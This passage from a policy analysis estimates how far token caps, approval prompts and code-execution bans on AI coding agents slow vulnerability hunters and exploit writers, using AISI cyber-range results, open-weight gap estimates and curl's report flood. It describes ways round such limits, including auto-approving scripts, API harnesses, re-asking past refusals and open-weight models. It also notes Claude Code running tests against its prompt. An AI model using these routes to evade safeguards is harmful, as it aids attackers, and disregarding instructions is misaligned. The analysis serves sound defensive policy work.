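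Long attack chains are not always expensive to find, though. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had agents and people look for weaknesses in the isolation of a computing environment. According to AISI, one model found a five-step way for an ordinary user to reach other users' data, for under £150 in tokens. AISI's engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

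### What a larger budget buys

The effect of a cap per run depends on what the agent would have done with more time. AISI and Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, measured this in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. Evaluators normally stop an agent after a modest number of tokens or steps, and until late 2025 this made little difference because models got stuck early. AISI raised its limit to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 steps. Recent models made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size, while older models gained less.

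AISI's success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. In its example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That works out to between five and six points per doubling, so a provider that halved a 50-million-token cap would lower the success rate only to about 25%. To bring it down to 5%, the provider would have to cut the cap to 2 million.

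An attacker could also split the same 50 million tokens into 25 separate runs of 2 million each. If each run had an independent 5% chance of solving the task, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.95²⁵, or 72%, compared with the 30% for one long run. But an average of 5% can also mean that the model always solves one task in twenty and never solves the others, in which case repeating the short runs would add nothing.

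Some real tasks can be solved by repeating runs, while others need longer runs. When Heelan asked o3 about the Kerberos flaw 100 times, it found the flaw in 8 runs. In AISI's tests, about 8% of tasks were solved only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A cap per run hinders tasks that need longer runs, at least until the attacker finds a way to carry work over from one run to the next.

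Attackers also have a financial reason to limit their own runs. Irregular suggests measuring cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high with a very small budget because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again because the runs still going have mostly gone wrong and keep using tokens. An attacker who wants to save money would stop each run near the lowest point, so a cap above that point would have little effect. The runs are cheap anyway. AISI's cost about $10 on average with the 50-million-token limit, and all cost less than $60.

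Limiting actions works less well than limiting tokens. XBOW gives its agents 80 actions per attempt, but Ziegler points out that a model can take many small steps or a few large ones. An agent under a strict action limit could put ten commands into one script.

### Simulated attacks on company networks

AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks that an agent has to take over. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Opus 4.6, and was still making progress as it approached the limit of 100 million tokens. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May a later version of Mythos Preview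 had finished The Last Ones twice as many times and had also finished Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial equipment.

In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a harder range, Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no attack route planted by its designers. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, but the two newer models solved it in every completed run. Antipov (2026) reports in *Двенадцать попыток — двенадцать успехов. GPT-6.2 прошла сложнейший киберполигон AISI* that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

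| Task | Model | Limit or cost per attempt | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | Up to 100 million tokens | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | Up to 100 million tokens | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, later version | Up to 100 million tokens | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | Median cost $429 | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | Median cost $168 | 12 of 12 |

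A five-hour cap would have interrupted every one of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy, so a limit on run length is a real obstacle to this kind of work. But the ranges mostly test whether a model can move through a network after someone has got in, not whether it can find an unknown flaw in a well-tested program. They were also easier than real networks in some ways. Nobody was defending them, and AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for Zero Energy. Antipov reports that a configuration error in Zero Energy also exposed some internal systems to the agents.

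### Why a fixed cap weakens over time

AISI has another set of tests, made up of shorter and more specialised tasks, on which it keeps a limit of 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time. The results therefore show how much more models can do under the same cap as they improve. For each model, AISI estimates the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that the model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 this was 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the figure had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, which is nearly a sixfold increase a year.

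Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then went well beyond that trend. The set contains six tasks that AISI thinks would take an expert more than eight hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt within the cap of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap. Six tasks is a small sample, and AISI has few human timings for them. Still, 2.5 million tokens, which Heelan's hardest run would have used in about ten minutes, were enough to do work that AISI estimates would take an expert a full day.

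METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models, publishes a better-known measure of the same type, called a time horizon, for software work in general. AISI calculated in May 2026 that METR's horizons had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every 4 months with Mythos Preview included. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that such abilities are also getting harder to measure.

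*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) defines a time horizon as the time people need for tasks that the AI completes with 50% probability. This is different from the time an agent can work without a person, and the agent may finish the tasks much faster than people do. A provider that capped runs at eight hours, expecting to stop anything that would take a person more than a working day, could let through work that takes people much longer than that.

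The human times also come from people who are new to the project. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares them to a new employee or a freelancer, so a maintainer who knows the code well might be much faster. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found the trend more reliable than the individual figures. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error in the human times would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With that error, a horizon given as 10 hours could be anywhere between about 4 and 23 hours.

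To keep a per-run cap effective, a provider would have to tighten it every few months. That would be awkward to explain to programmers, whose runs would get shorter even though they were paying for better models.

### Approval by the person who gave the order

Claude Code could originally read files freely but had to ask the user before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of these requests. That rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most actions a coding agent proposes are harmless. But Anthropic also found that users paid less attention to each request the more they saw, and it noticed signs of this approval fatigue within weeks of the launch.

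Anthropic then added the sandbox, which lets Claude Code do most of its work without asking for permission, and permission requests fell by 84%. It has since built an automatic mode that approves safer actions and catches about 83% of cases where the agent goes further than it should. Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often, so they seem to watch for trouble instead of checking each step.

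Requiring approval protects against actions the user doesn't want. A programmer who sees that the agent is about to delete the wrong folder can refuse. But someone looking for a flaw in a video library will approve a command that builds the library with a sanitizer and runs it on a malformed file, because that is what they asked for. Anthropic's test with the tricked employee showed that a check based on the user's wishes can do little when the harmful instruction comes from the user.

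Required approval would still slow a bug hunter down. If a run needs 200 commands and each approval takes five seconds, the user spends about 17 minutes per run approving commands. A search with 1,000 runs would take about 280 hours of approvals, or seven weeks of full-time work. If a sandbox removed 84% of the requests, as it did for ordinary users of Claude Code, the total would fall to about 45 hours. Nobody could leave the agent working overnight, which would have ruled out the overnight run that produced an exploit for Anthropic's engineers.

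These figures apply only if a person answers the approval requests. With a local agent or the API, the requests appear in software on the customer's machine, where a short script can approve every one. A provider has more control over its hosted agents, but it would still have to distinguish a person's clicks from a program's.

Approval would be a stronger limit if it came from someone other than the user. An employer could require a colleague to approve certain commands, but a person working alone has no colleague. The provider's staff could approve commands instead, at least for a few customers. They would have to read hundreds of commands per run and decide whether each one was part of a repair or an attack, but limiting tools was appealing because it avoided that judgement.

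## Estimating the delay

If an AI coding product can't run code, a bug hunter can still confirm a candidate vulnerability, but a person has to do the work instead of a machine. Simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the resulting delay.

### The price of one confirmed flaw

Let *c* be the cost of one run of the model, *r* the average number of real flaws it reports per run, *p* the precision, and *t* the cost of checking one candidate. To get one real flaw, the hunter needs 1/*r* runs on average, which cost *c*/*r*. Each real flaw arrives among 1/*p* candidates, counting itself, and checking them all costs *t*/*p*. So:

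cost per confirmed flaw = *c*/*r* + *t*/*p*

Heelan's test of o3 on 3,300 lines of Linux code supplies two of the four values. In 100 runs, o3 reported the Kerberos flaw 8 times and made 28 false reports, so *r* is 0.08 and *p* is 8 out of 36, or 22%. Heelan gives neither the price of a run nor the time each report took to check, so the values used for both below are assumptions.

- *c* is $1. Each run sent o3 about 27,000 tokens of code.
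- *t* is $150 when a person does the checking, which pays for an hour of a specialist's time. Heelan could have walked a colleague through the real flaw in ten minutes, but showing that an unfamiliar report is wrong usually takes longer.
- *t* is $35 when an agent does the checking by running the program. This figure comes from Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, who spent about $2,200 on having Mythos Preview try to crash Windows, with three attempts at each of 21 known flaws. It is probably too high for open-source code, which is easier to work with.

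The search takes 12.5 runs on average and costs $12.50. A person then has to check 4.5 candidates, which costs $675 and brings the total to about $690. If an agent checks them instead, the total is about $170. The ban therefore makes a confirmed flaw four times as expensive, but the increase of about $520 and four and a half hours of expert work would matter little to a criminal group that expected to make money from the flaw.

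All eight correct reports described the same flaw, so $690 is the expected cost of confirming that flaw once and can't be used as the cost of finding each new flaw.

The formula is wrong in both directions. It underestimates the ban's effect because it assumes that a model reports as many real flaws without execution as with it. An agent that tests its ideas can also find flaws it had not suspected, as Big Sleep did in SQLite. The formula also assumes that an automatic check is enough to confirm a flaw, which makes the ban look stronger than it is. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) cites a result from the CyberGym benchmark paper, in which people sorted through 759 crashes caused by AI agents and confirmed nine zero-days.

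### What better reading does to the sum

Precision affects this estimate more than any other input. When Heelan gave o3 12,000 lines of code at once, it produced about 50 false reports for each real one, a precision of about 2%. In the table, only the precision changes, and the search cost stays at $12.50.

| Precision | A person checks | An agent checks | Extra cost of checking by hand | Expert hours |
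|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $7,510 | $1,760 | $5,750 | 50 |
| 22% | $690 | $170 | $520 | 4.5 |
| 50% | $310 | $80 | $230 | 2 |
| 90% | $180 | $50 | $130 | 1.1 |

As models get better at reading code, a ban on execution delays the attacker less. It adds more than a working week of expert time per real flaw when 2% of reported flaws are real, and about an hour when 90% are. The ratio barely changes, because checking still takes most of the time in every row. But an attacker whose model is right 90% of the time might skip checking and go straight to writing exploits, accepting that one in ten attempts will be wasted.

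Checking by hand adds proportionally less to the total cost when the search is expensive. Each finding in the OpenBSD search cost roughly $500, although that included testing. If a search cost $500 per real flaw and nine in ten candidates were real, checking by hand would raise the total from about $540 to $670, an increase of about a quarter.

The table also shows why an attacker might prefer a weaker model. A model with 22% precision and automatic checking costs $170 per confirmed flaw, slightly less than a model with 90% precision whose reports a person has to check. The comparison assumes equal search costs, but a weaker model will often need more runs. Even so, a provider that withholds code execution gives up much of its product's advantage over a weaker competitor that allows it.

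### The cheapest way round

Attackers don't have to use the restricted product as its provider intended, so the delay a limit causes is how much longer the fastest remaining alternative takes than the unrestricted product would. Attackers have three obvious alternatives.

One option is to use the limited product and run its proofs of concept on a laptop. Testing a single candidate this way takes minutes, so $150 is too high a value for *t* whenever the test gives a clear result.

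Attackers can also connect their own harness to the API, where the customer controls execution. Fort scanned the FreeBSD and OpenBSD kernels and ran all the comparisons between models over one weekend, for under $100 in API fees. That work did not involve running the code, but a harness that does run it can also be quick to set up, because open-source coding agents already exist. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes how Vidoc Security used one of them, OpenCode, with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 to try to replicate Anthropic's showcase results. If the provider sells the same model through an unrestricted API, the limits delay a competent programmer only once, by a few days at most, because finding further flaws takes no longer than it would have without them.

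The last alternative is a weaker model with no limits. If the provider restricts the API as strictly as everything else, the delay depends on how much weaker that model is. For some flaws, the difference is too small to matter. In Fort's tests, GPT-OSS-120B, a small model that anyone can download, found the FreeBSD overflow in the full file in all three runs and correctly did not flag the repaired version in any of three runs.

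Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* reports that AISLE, which combines commercial models with open models it tuned itself, found 6 of 18 recently disclosed curl vulnerabilities, while Mythos Preview found one. Nobody matched the effort behind the two figures, so they aren't a fair comparison of the models, but they are reasonable evidence that attackers targeting curl did not need Mythos Preview.

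### How far open-weight models trail

Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run the model. Its developer can train it to refuse requests, but cannot enforce a tool limit on someone else's computer or withdraw the model later. The longest delay a closed provider can impose by restricting its own products is therefore roughly the time the best open-weight models take to match the best closed ones.

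AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap between leading open-weight models and the frontier at 4 to 7 months in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks and ten at The Last Ones, its simulated company network. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran its own tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* describes the index of cyber ability that the research group Epoch AI uses to track the same gap.

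| Open-weight model | Evaluation | Comparable closed model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, The Last Ones | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, short tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's index (Barry) | The best at the time | 6–7 months |

The open models were also cheaper. On tasks that both models in each pair always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. AISI calculated these figures from advertised prices, so the real cost of running the open models may differ. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but AISI overcame the refusals by asking again.

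The Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. According to noze, it uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all its gains came from further training. This suggests that open-weight developers can catch up quite a long way without paying to train a new base model.

In September, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compared GLM-5.3 with Anthropic's own models and found that it could build complete exploits by itself. Five months earlier, Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview as the first model able to do so. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, and has argued for restricted release, so it has some interest in this conclusion, but CAISI had also called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber work.

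The gap seems to be wider for exploitation than for finding and triggering flaws. Baptista and Chen give Z.ai's own comparison of GLM-5.3 with Mythos 5, a later model than Mythos Preview. On CyberGym, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%, though scores this high may hide a difference on harder problems. On ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, into exploits, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview managed to run its own code on 21 of the 41 flaws. Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, scored 32% in CAISI's tests, already better than GLM-5.2.

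Open models still have trouble with longer attacks. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model.

Open-weight developers can add a short delay by holding back the weights at first. Z.ai initially gave GLM-5.3 to selected partners, and an AI governance researcher quoted by Baptista and Chen thought Z.ai was the first Chinese lab to justify withholding weights on safety grounds. The announcement was on 14 August, and CAISI published its assessment of the open-weight model on 17 September, so the weights stayed private for about a month at most.

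### Skilled groups and novices

An intelligence service or an established criminal group already has fuzzers, test machines and people who can read a crash report. It can write a harness in a few days or adapt an existing one. For such a group, *t* is low with or without the provider's tools, and a ban on execution in a chat window or coding agent slows it very little. Limits that also cover the API would slow it more, by pushing it towards an open-weight model.

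Heelan could sort o3's good reports from its bad ones because he was an expert who already knew the code. A novice might need ten hours per candidate instead of one, which at 22% precision comes to 45 hours per real flaw, and would still misjudge some candidates. Code execution helps novices most because it allows automatic checking. For memory errors, this removes most of that work, since a novice can understand that the program crashed without knowing why.

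The delay a ban would impose on novices is less certain. A patient beginner can follow a chat model's instructions on how to install a sanitizer and what to type. Beginners can also rent an open-weight model from a hosting company and connect it to a ready-made agent, which takes some learning but no security expertise. Xiao and colleagues conclude that a lone operator can now turn a month of patches into exploits with "no specialized expertise", but they tested models, not novices. The engineers at Anthropic who got an exploit overnight had no security training, but they were professional programmers with access to the company's best model.

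Some attackers who give up on finding vulnerabilities will also still attack in other ways. Axios cites Verizon figures showing that only about a quarter of attacks on companies with fewer than 1,000 employees involved exploiting a vulnerability.

No public experiment appears to have measured the full delay these limits cause. Desai and colleagues removed run-time feedback, XBOW removed the live site and AISI varied the token budget, but each changed only one part of the system and gave the attacker no other tools to use instead. A full test would give experts and beginners the same model with and without the limits, let them use any other tools they could get, and measure how long they took to find and confirm a flaw. Until somebody runs one, estimates like those above depend heavily on the assumed value of *t*.

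### Hours to exploit, weeks to patch

The clearest test of whether a delay is long enough is an N-day, a vulnerability that is public but that some users have not yet patched. The patch shows attackers where to look, so precision hardly matters. The delay is long enough if users can install the update before attackers write an exploit.

This used to take attackers weeks. Xiao and colleagues recall that the WannaCry worm struck 59 days after Microsoft released the patch for the flaw it used. They also cite a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, in which 16 of 25 vulnerabilities took a month or more to exploit.

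They then gave Mythos Preview 18 security patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine. The model had a command line and builds of the engine from before and after each fix, but no internet access. It produced its first crash in about 12 minutes and its first working exploit in just under an hour. After roughly 12 hours it had exploits for eight of the flaws. Opus 4.8 managed two, and Opus 4.6 managed one. The exploits worked on the engine alone, so an attacker would still have had to escape the browser's sandbox and get victims to open a malicious page.

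Defenders needed far longer. For these patches, Mozilla took a median of 19 days after publishing a fix in its source code to release a version of Firefox that contained it. On Windows, Mythos Preview built eight complete exploits from 21 patches for $15,700. Microsoft's Autopatch service takes about seven days to offer an update to 90% of a company's devices, and it forces a restart on day 11.

To protect those users, a limit would have to add one to three weeks to each exploit. An attacker with only a chat window would have to copy each command to a terminal and paste back the result. If that takes two minutes and an exploit takes 500 commands, the attacker would need about 17 hours, or two working days, and would finish well before those users get the new Firefox. But the Firefox test involved roughly 100 attempts, which would take one person about 40 weeks by hand. A ban on execution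 that attackers could not get around would therefore do little to protect users from an exploit for any single flaw, but it would do a lot to prevent one person from exploiting a whole month's patches. An attacker with an API and a harness could make the same 100 attempts in hours.

The open-weight gap is a much longer delay than either patching period. In June 2026 the best open-weight model was about level with Opus 4.6, which had managed a single Firefox exploit and none on Windows, so attackers without access to Mythos Preview could probably have built few of these exploits with AI alone. Fasano and colleagues say that defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities during this head start. But defenders had the head start because Anthropic withheld the model from the public. If Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview to the public through an unrestricted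 API and removed only the shell tool from its coding agent, attackers could have had the same ability within days.

A zero-day has no patch yet, so a few more months matter only if a defender finds the flaw in that time and users then install the fix. By late October 2026, fixing flaws had become harder than finding them. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures that people had started to call "Black October", and cites reporting that the specialists who respond to such emergencies were already strained.

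## What developers and defenders lose

Most people who use a coding agent never look for vulnerabilities, but all three limits would apply to them too. The loss would depend on the task. Upgrading a library is a representative example because programmers do it often and get many security fixes that way.

### One library upgrade under each limit

*Who Broke Me?* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes a chat-bot plugin called hubot-coffeepoll, which runs polls about coffee shops. It uses lodash, a library of small JavaScript functions, to pick three candidate venues at random. In the old version of lodash, `_.sample()` returned as many random items as the caller requested. In the new version, it always returns one item, and a new function, `_.sampleSize()`, returns the requested number. After the upgrade the plugin still runs, but its list of venues is empty and six tests fail. The error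 messages list only the test file, not lodash.

With full tools, an agent can run the failing test with both versions of lodash and compare the results. Chen and colleagues built BBCFixer, a tool that does this automatically. It records every call into the library and identifies the most likely cause among the calls that returned something different. Given that result, an agent named the cause within 5 steps and made the one-line repair after 26. Another agent with the same command line but without the comparison kept rewriting the function that picks the winning venue, and reached its 100-step limit without changing the faulty call.

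If the harness blocks the agent from running programs, the agent can still read the plugin and the new copy of lodash. A capable agent could find the fault from the code, which shows that `_.sample()` now returns one item. But the developer has to run the tests, paste the six failures into the conversation, apply the agent's fix and run the tests again. If the fix is wrong, the developer has to report the new results and try another one.

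Without network access, the agent can't download the new version of lodash or read its online changelog. The developer can install the new version with one command before the session starts, and the agent does the rest as before. The changelog might have helped here. One agent in the experiment, told to search the documentation first, found only a link to the changelog and ran out of steps.

A cap of 20 steps would have stopped the successful agent after it found the cause but before it made the fix. The developer could then have made the one-line change by hand or passed the agent's notes to a new run. The agent that was rewriting the wrong function would only have failed sooner.

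Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison on 100 upgrades, chosen because the error message does not show which line needs changing. BBCFixer's evidence raised the success rate from 50% to 58% with one model and from 60% to 67% with another. Every agent in the study could run code, so these gains come from running the right test. Without BBCFixer's evidence, the agents mostly edited by trial and error, and in about two thirds of the failed runs they never identified the library function that had changed.

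### Agents that may not run the tests

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) directly measured how a ban on execution affects bug fixing in *To Run or Not to Run*. They gave three coding agents 200 ordinary bugs from SWE-bench and varied only how much code the agents could run. At the strictest setting, the researchers told the agents in the prompt not to run tests and left the projects' dependencies uninstalled. The table shows the percentage of bugs each agent fixed.

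| Agent and model | Set of bugs | Execution banned | Execution allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | Lite | 63 | 64 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | Verified | 64 | 67 |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | Lite | 74 | 73 |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | Verified | 73 | 75 |
| OpenCode, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Lite | 7 | 6 |
| OpenCode, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Verified | 13 | 14 |

The average difference for the two commercial agents is 1.25 percentage points, and none of the differences is statistically significant. Claude Code sometimes ran tests despite the prompt, so the researchers repeated one set with the test commands blocked in software. Claude Code then fixed 63 bugs, compared with 67 when it could run anything. With only 100 bugs in each comparison, a real loss of a few points could easily look like chance.

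The ban also saved money. Claude Code used 56% to 62% fewer tokens without execution and finished in about half the time.

Lin and colleagues looked into why running code helped so little. Each task came with a description of the bug, and in the tasks that the commercial agents solved both with and without running code, they nearly always edited a correct file in either setting. More than half of all their attempts involved a single edit. When the agents failed, their own tests often misled them. Among the bugs that Claude Code could not fix in either setting, its patch had passed at least one of its own test runs in 81% of the cases where it ran any, and the figure for Codex was 100%.

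Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) found a similar dependence on test quality in *ExecCritic*. Their repair agent, built on a small Qwen model, fixed 61.2% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified without supplied tests, 57.3% with tests written by a second agent using the same model, and 65.3% with tests written by GPT-5.6 Sol.

So programmers would lose surprisingly few correct patches on bugs like these if execution were banned. But Lin and colleagues identified the correct patches by running hidden tests, which a developer doesn't have. If 64 patches in 100 are correct, the developer still has to find out which ones. That is quick if the project has a good test suite, because the developer can run it with one command before accepting a patch. Otherwise, the developer has to write tests or review the change line by line.

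These results partly conflict with Anthropic's statement that coding agents are of limited use without access to files, the command line and the network. Anthropic sells such an agent and gives no measurements for the claim, and the agent that lost one to four points in Lin and colleagues' tests was Anthropic's own. But the statement covers all three kinds of access together, and an agent that could not open files would certainly be much less useful. Anthropic also reports that its developers have become more productive since the company gave Claude access that it would have refused a year earlier.

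The tests are weaker evidence about harder work. The models are about a year old, and the bugs came with descriptions, whereas the coffee-shop plugin came with six misleading error messages. Lin and colleagues expect that running code may matter more for security flaws and for making programs faster.

### Vulnerabilities in new code

Coding agents also introduce vulnerabilities, and running the code is a good way to catch them. In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, Le, Jang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4-mini write programs and then revise them over five rounds, with feedback from one of four sources. One source was their own system, FALCON, which attacks the program with short scripts, records what happens and judges the recording. Hidden tests measured whether the programs worked and were secure.

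| Source of feedback | Runs the program? | Gain by its own verdicts | Gain on the hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| FALCON | Yes | 33.3 points | 25.2 points |
| CodeQL, a conventional code scanner | No | 5.0 points | 6.7 points |
| A model reading the source | No | 16.0 points | None |
| A model writing tests with expected results | Yes | 11.8 points | −1.7 points |

The model that read the source approved more and more programs, but the programs didn't get any safer. Running the code was not enough either, since the tests with expected results did slightly worse than doing nothing. Those tests are difficult because a model has to predict the correct outcome of an attack in advance, whereas FALCON only has to detect a bad outcome afterwards.

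The gains shrank on larger projects. When Le and colleagues put FALCON inside full coding agents, the share of tasks that passed the security tests rose by only three to five percentage points. Still, if a ban on execution left more flaws in new software, it would work against its purpose of protecting people from vulnerabilities.

### Repairing a known flaw

Defenders need to run code most when they repair a vulnerability. *DebugHarness* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug in mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language. mruby saves time by keeping a cache of the functions it has recently looked up. When a program deleted a function, mruby did not clear the cache, and later tried to call the function that no longer existed. The sanitizer's report named the file where the program crashed. The mistake was in another file, in a function that had finished running long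 before the crash and so did not appear in the report.

An agent that only reads code tends to patch the place where the program crashed. With a debugger that can run the program backwards, it can mark the corrupted memory and find what last changed it. Sun and colleagues built a system that works this way and tested it on 200 real vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs, using DeepSeek V3.2. The system repaired 89.5% of them with all its debuggers, 82% with only a standard debugger that cannot run backwards, and 77% with no debugger.

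For use-after-free flaws, the drop was larger, from 86.7% to 70.6%, because finding the cause often means tracing where the program freed the memory. But the system repaired five flaws only when it had no debuggers, mostly because the compiler had rearranged the program so much that the debugger's information was wrong.

The loss of 12.5 points is much larger than Lin and colleagues found for ordinary bugs, and it may underestimate the effect of a full ban. Even without debuggers, the system started with an input known to crash the program. It may also have been able to rebuild the program and replay the crash to check its patch, which a ban would prevent.

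### curl and the reports that strangers send

Repair can start only after someone decides that a report is worth acting on, and even companies with staff for this struggle. In Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention*, the security company Palo Alto Networks says it found 75 bugs with Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, compared with its usual 5 to 10 a month. About 30% of the models' findings were false, though the rate fell after the company taught the model about the software it was searching. Cisco warned that false claims are common enough to make "unreviewed output worthless".

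Open-source maintainers have to handle reports from anyone who sends one, and at curl the nature of that problem has changed. In *curl up 2026 summary*, Stenberg (2026) recalls years of complaints about "AI slop", meaning confident reports of flaws that did not exist, and then closing the programme that paid people for reports. Stenberg calls the period that began around March 2026 "high quality chaos". By May, according to a post that Willison (2026) quotes, reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, more than one a day. They were better than ever, and Stenberg was working longer hours than ever to keep up.

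Though the reports are better, most still do not describe vulnerabilities. daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, a summary of another of Stenberg's posts, puts the confirmed share at 15% to 16%. A professional review did no better by this measure. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, reports that an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits spent a week on curl in June in a project with OpenAI, and that curl was treating one of the 22 resulting issues as a confirmed vulnerability.

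Curl's maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports throughout July. Stenberg (2026) describes the relief of returning to features and documentation that the reports had crowded out. No emergency arose, although Stenberg admits that nobody yet knows whether attackers exploited the pause. Maintainers can't ignore reports indefinitely, because some of them matter. Curl's October release fixed 22 vulnerabilities, including its first high-severity one since 2023. The project has since made reports of low and medium severity public, and Stenberg invites outsiders to help assess them.

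In November, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, which searches important open-source projects on Anthropic's own machines, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. The findings came with proofs of concept. Stenberg gives the maintainers' verdicts:

- 5 were vulnerabilities, all of low severity.
- 36 were ordinary bugs.
- 3 were not bugs at all.
- 1 was completely wrong, and following its advice would have introduced the flaw it warned about.

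Only four of the 45 reports failed to identify a real problem. In May, someone had used Mythos Preview to analyse curl without running it, and three of the five vulnerabilities reported as confirmed had been false. The two searches differed in other ways, but the results fit the earlier evidence that running the program removes false reports.

The proofs of concept did not save the maintainers much work, though. They still had to decide whether each fault could hurt anyone, and usually had to write the fix themselves even when the scanner had proposed one. If each report takes an hour, maintainers spend nine hours per confirmed vulnerability. Stenberg considers the reports high in quality but thinks they classify bugs as vulnerabilities far too readily, and says curl may reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial.

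A sanitizer can't judge whether code does what it is supposed to do. Curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by November, and its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, attributes only 14 of them to mistakes that a memory-safe language such as Rust would probably have prevented. Those are roughly the kind that sanitizers detect. Recognizing the other 67 requires knowing how curl is supposed to behave.

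A ban on execution might reduce the number of reports, since some people would stop submitting them. The rest would send untested claims that maintainers would have to test themselves. Curl's maintainers had to do this in 2025, and the project closed its bug bounty.

### Whether the limits hurt defenders more

When the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, dozens of security experts signed an open letter arguing that this would hurt the people who repair software. *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes the risk that companies will turn to weaker tools or Chinese models. Because the dispute was about a whole model, whether the same argument applies to limits on tools such as code execution needs to be tested separately.

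Curl's 45 reports allow a rough estimate of how much time a ban on code execution would add for attackers and defenders. A defender has to check every report, while an attacker can stop at the first real vulnerability. With 5 real vulnerabilities among the 45 reports, checked in random order, finding one takes about 8 checks on average. If the ban adds an hour to each check, it adds about 8 hours to the attacker's work and 45 to the defender's.

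But the attacker then has to write an exploit, which the defender doesn't, and this takes far more trial and error than anything the defender does. Copying commands by hand for one exploit would take about 17 hours by the estimate used for Firefox, bringing the attacker's total to 25. Curl's maintainers can also check a patch with the thousands of tests they already have. By this count the defender still loses more hours than the attacker, but less than twice as many, and the attacker might find that none of the five flaws is worth exploiting.

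How easily people can avoid the limits probably matters more than these hours. Attackers and defenders who need code execution can both build a harness on the API or download an open-weight model. DebugHarness repaired flaws with an open-weight model for about nine cents each. But many companies allow only approved products, and a volunteer who maintains a software library may never set up anything beyond the standard coding agent. Lee Klarich of Palo Alto Networks told Axios that attackers also have less to learn before these models become useful to them, because they already know how to exploit software.

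The claim therefore holds for limits that cover only chat and coding agents. Determined attackers would leave those products, while ordinary developers and small projects would stay and do the testing by hand. The claim is weaker for limits that also cover the API, because attackers would lose the strongest model's help with exploits.

### Exceptions for defenders

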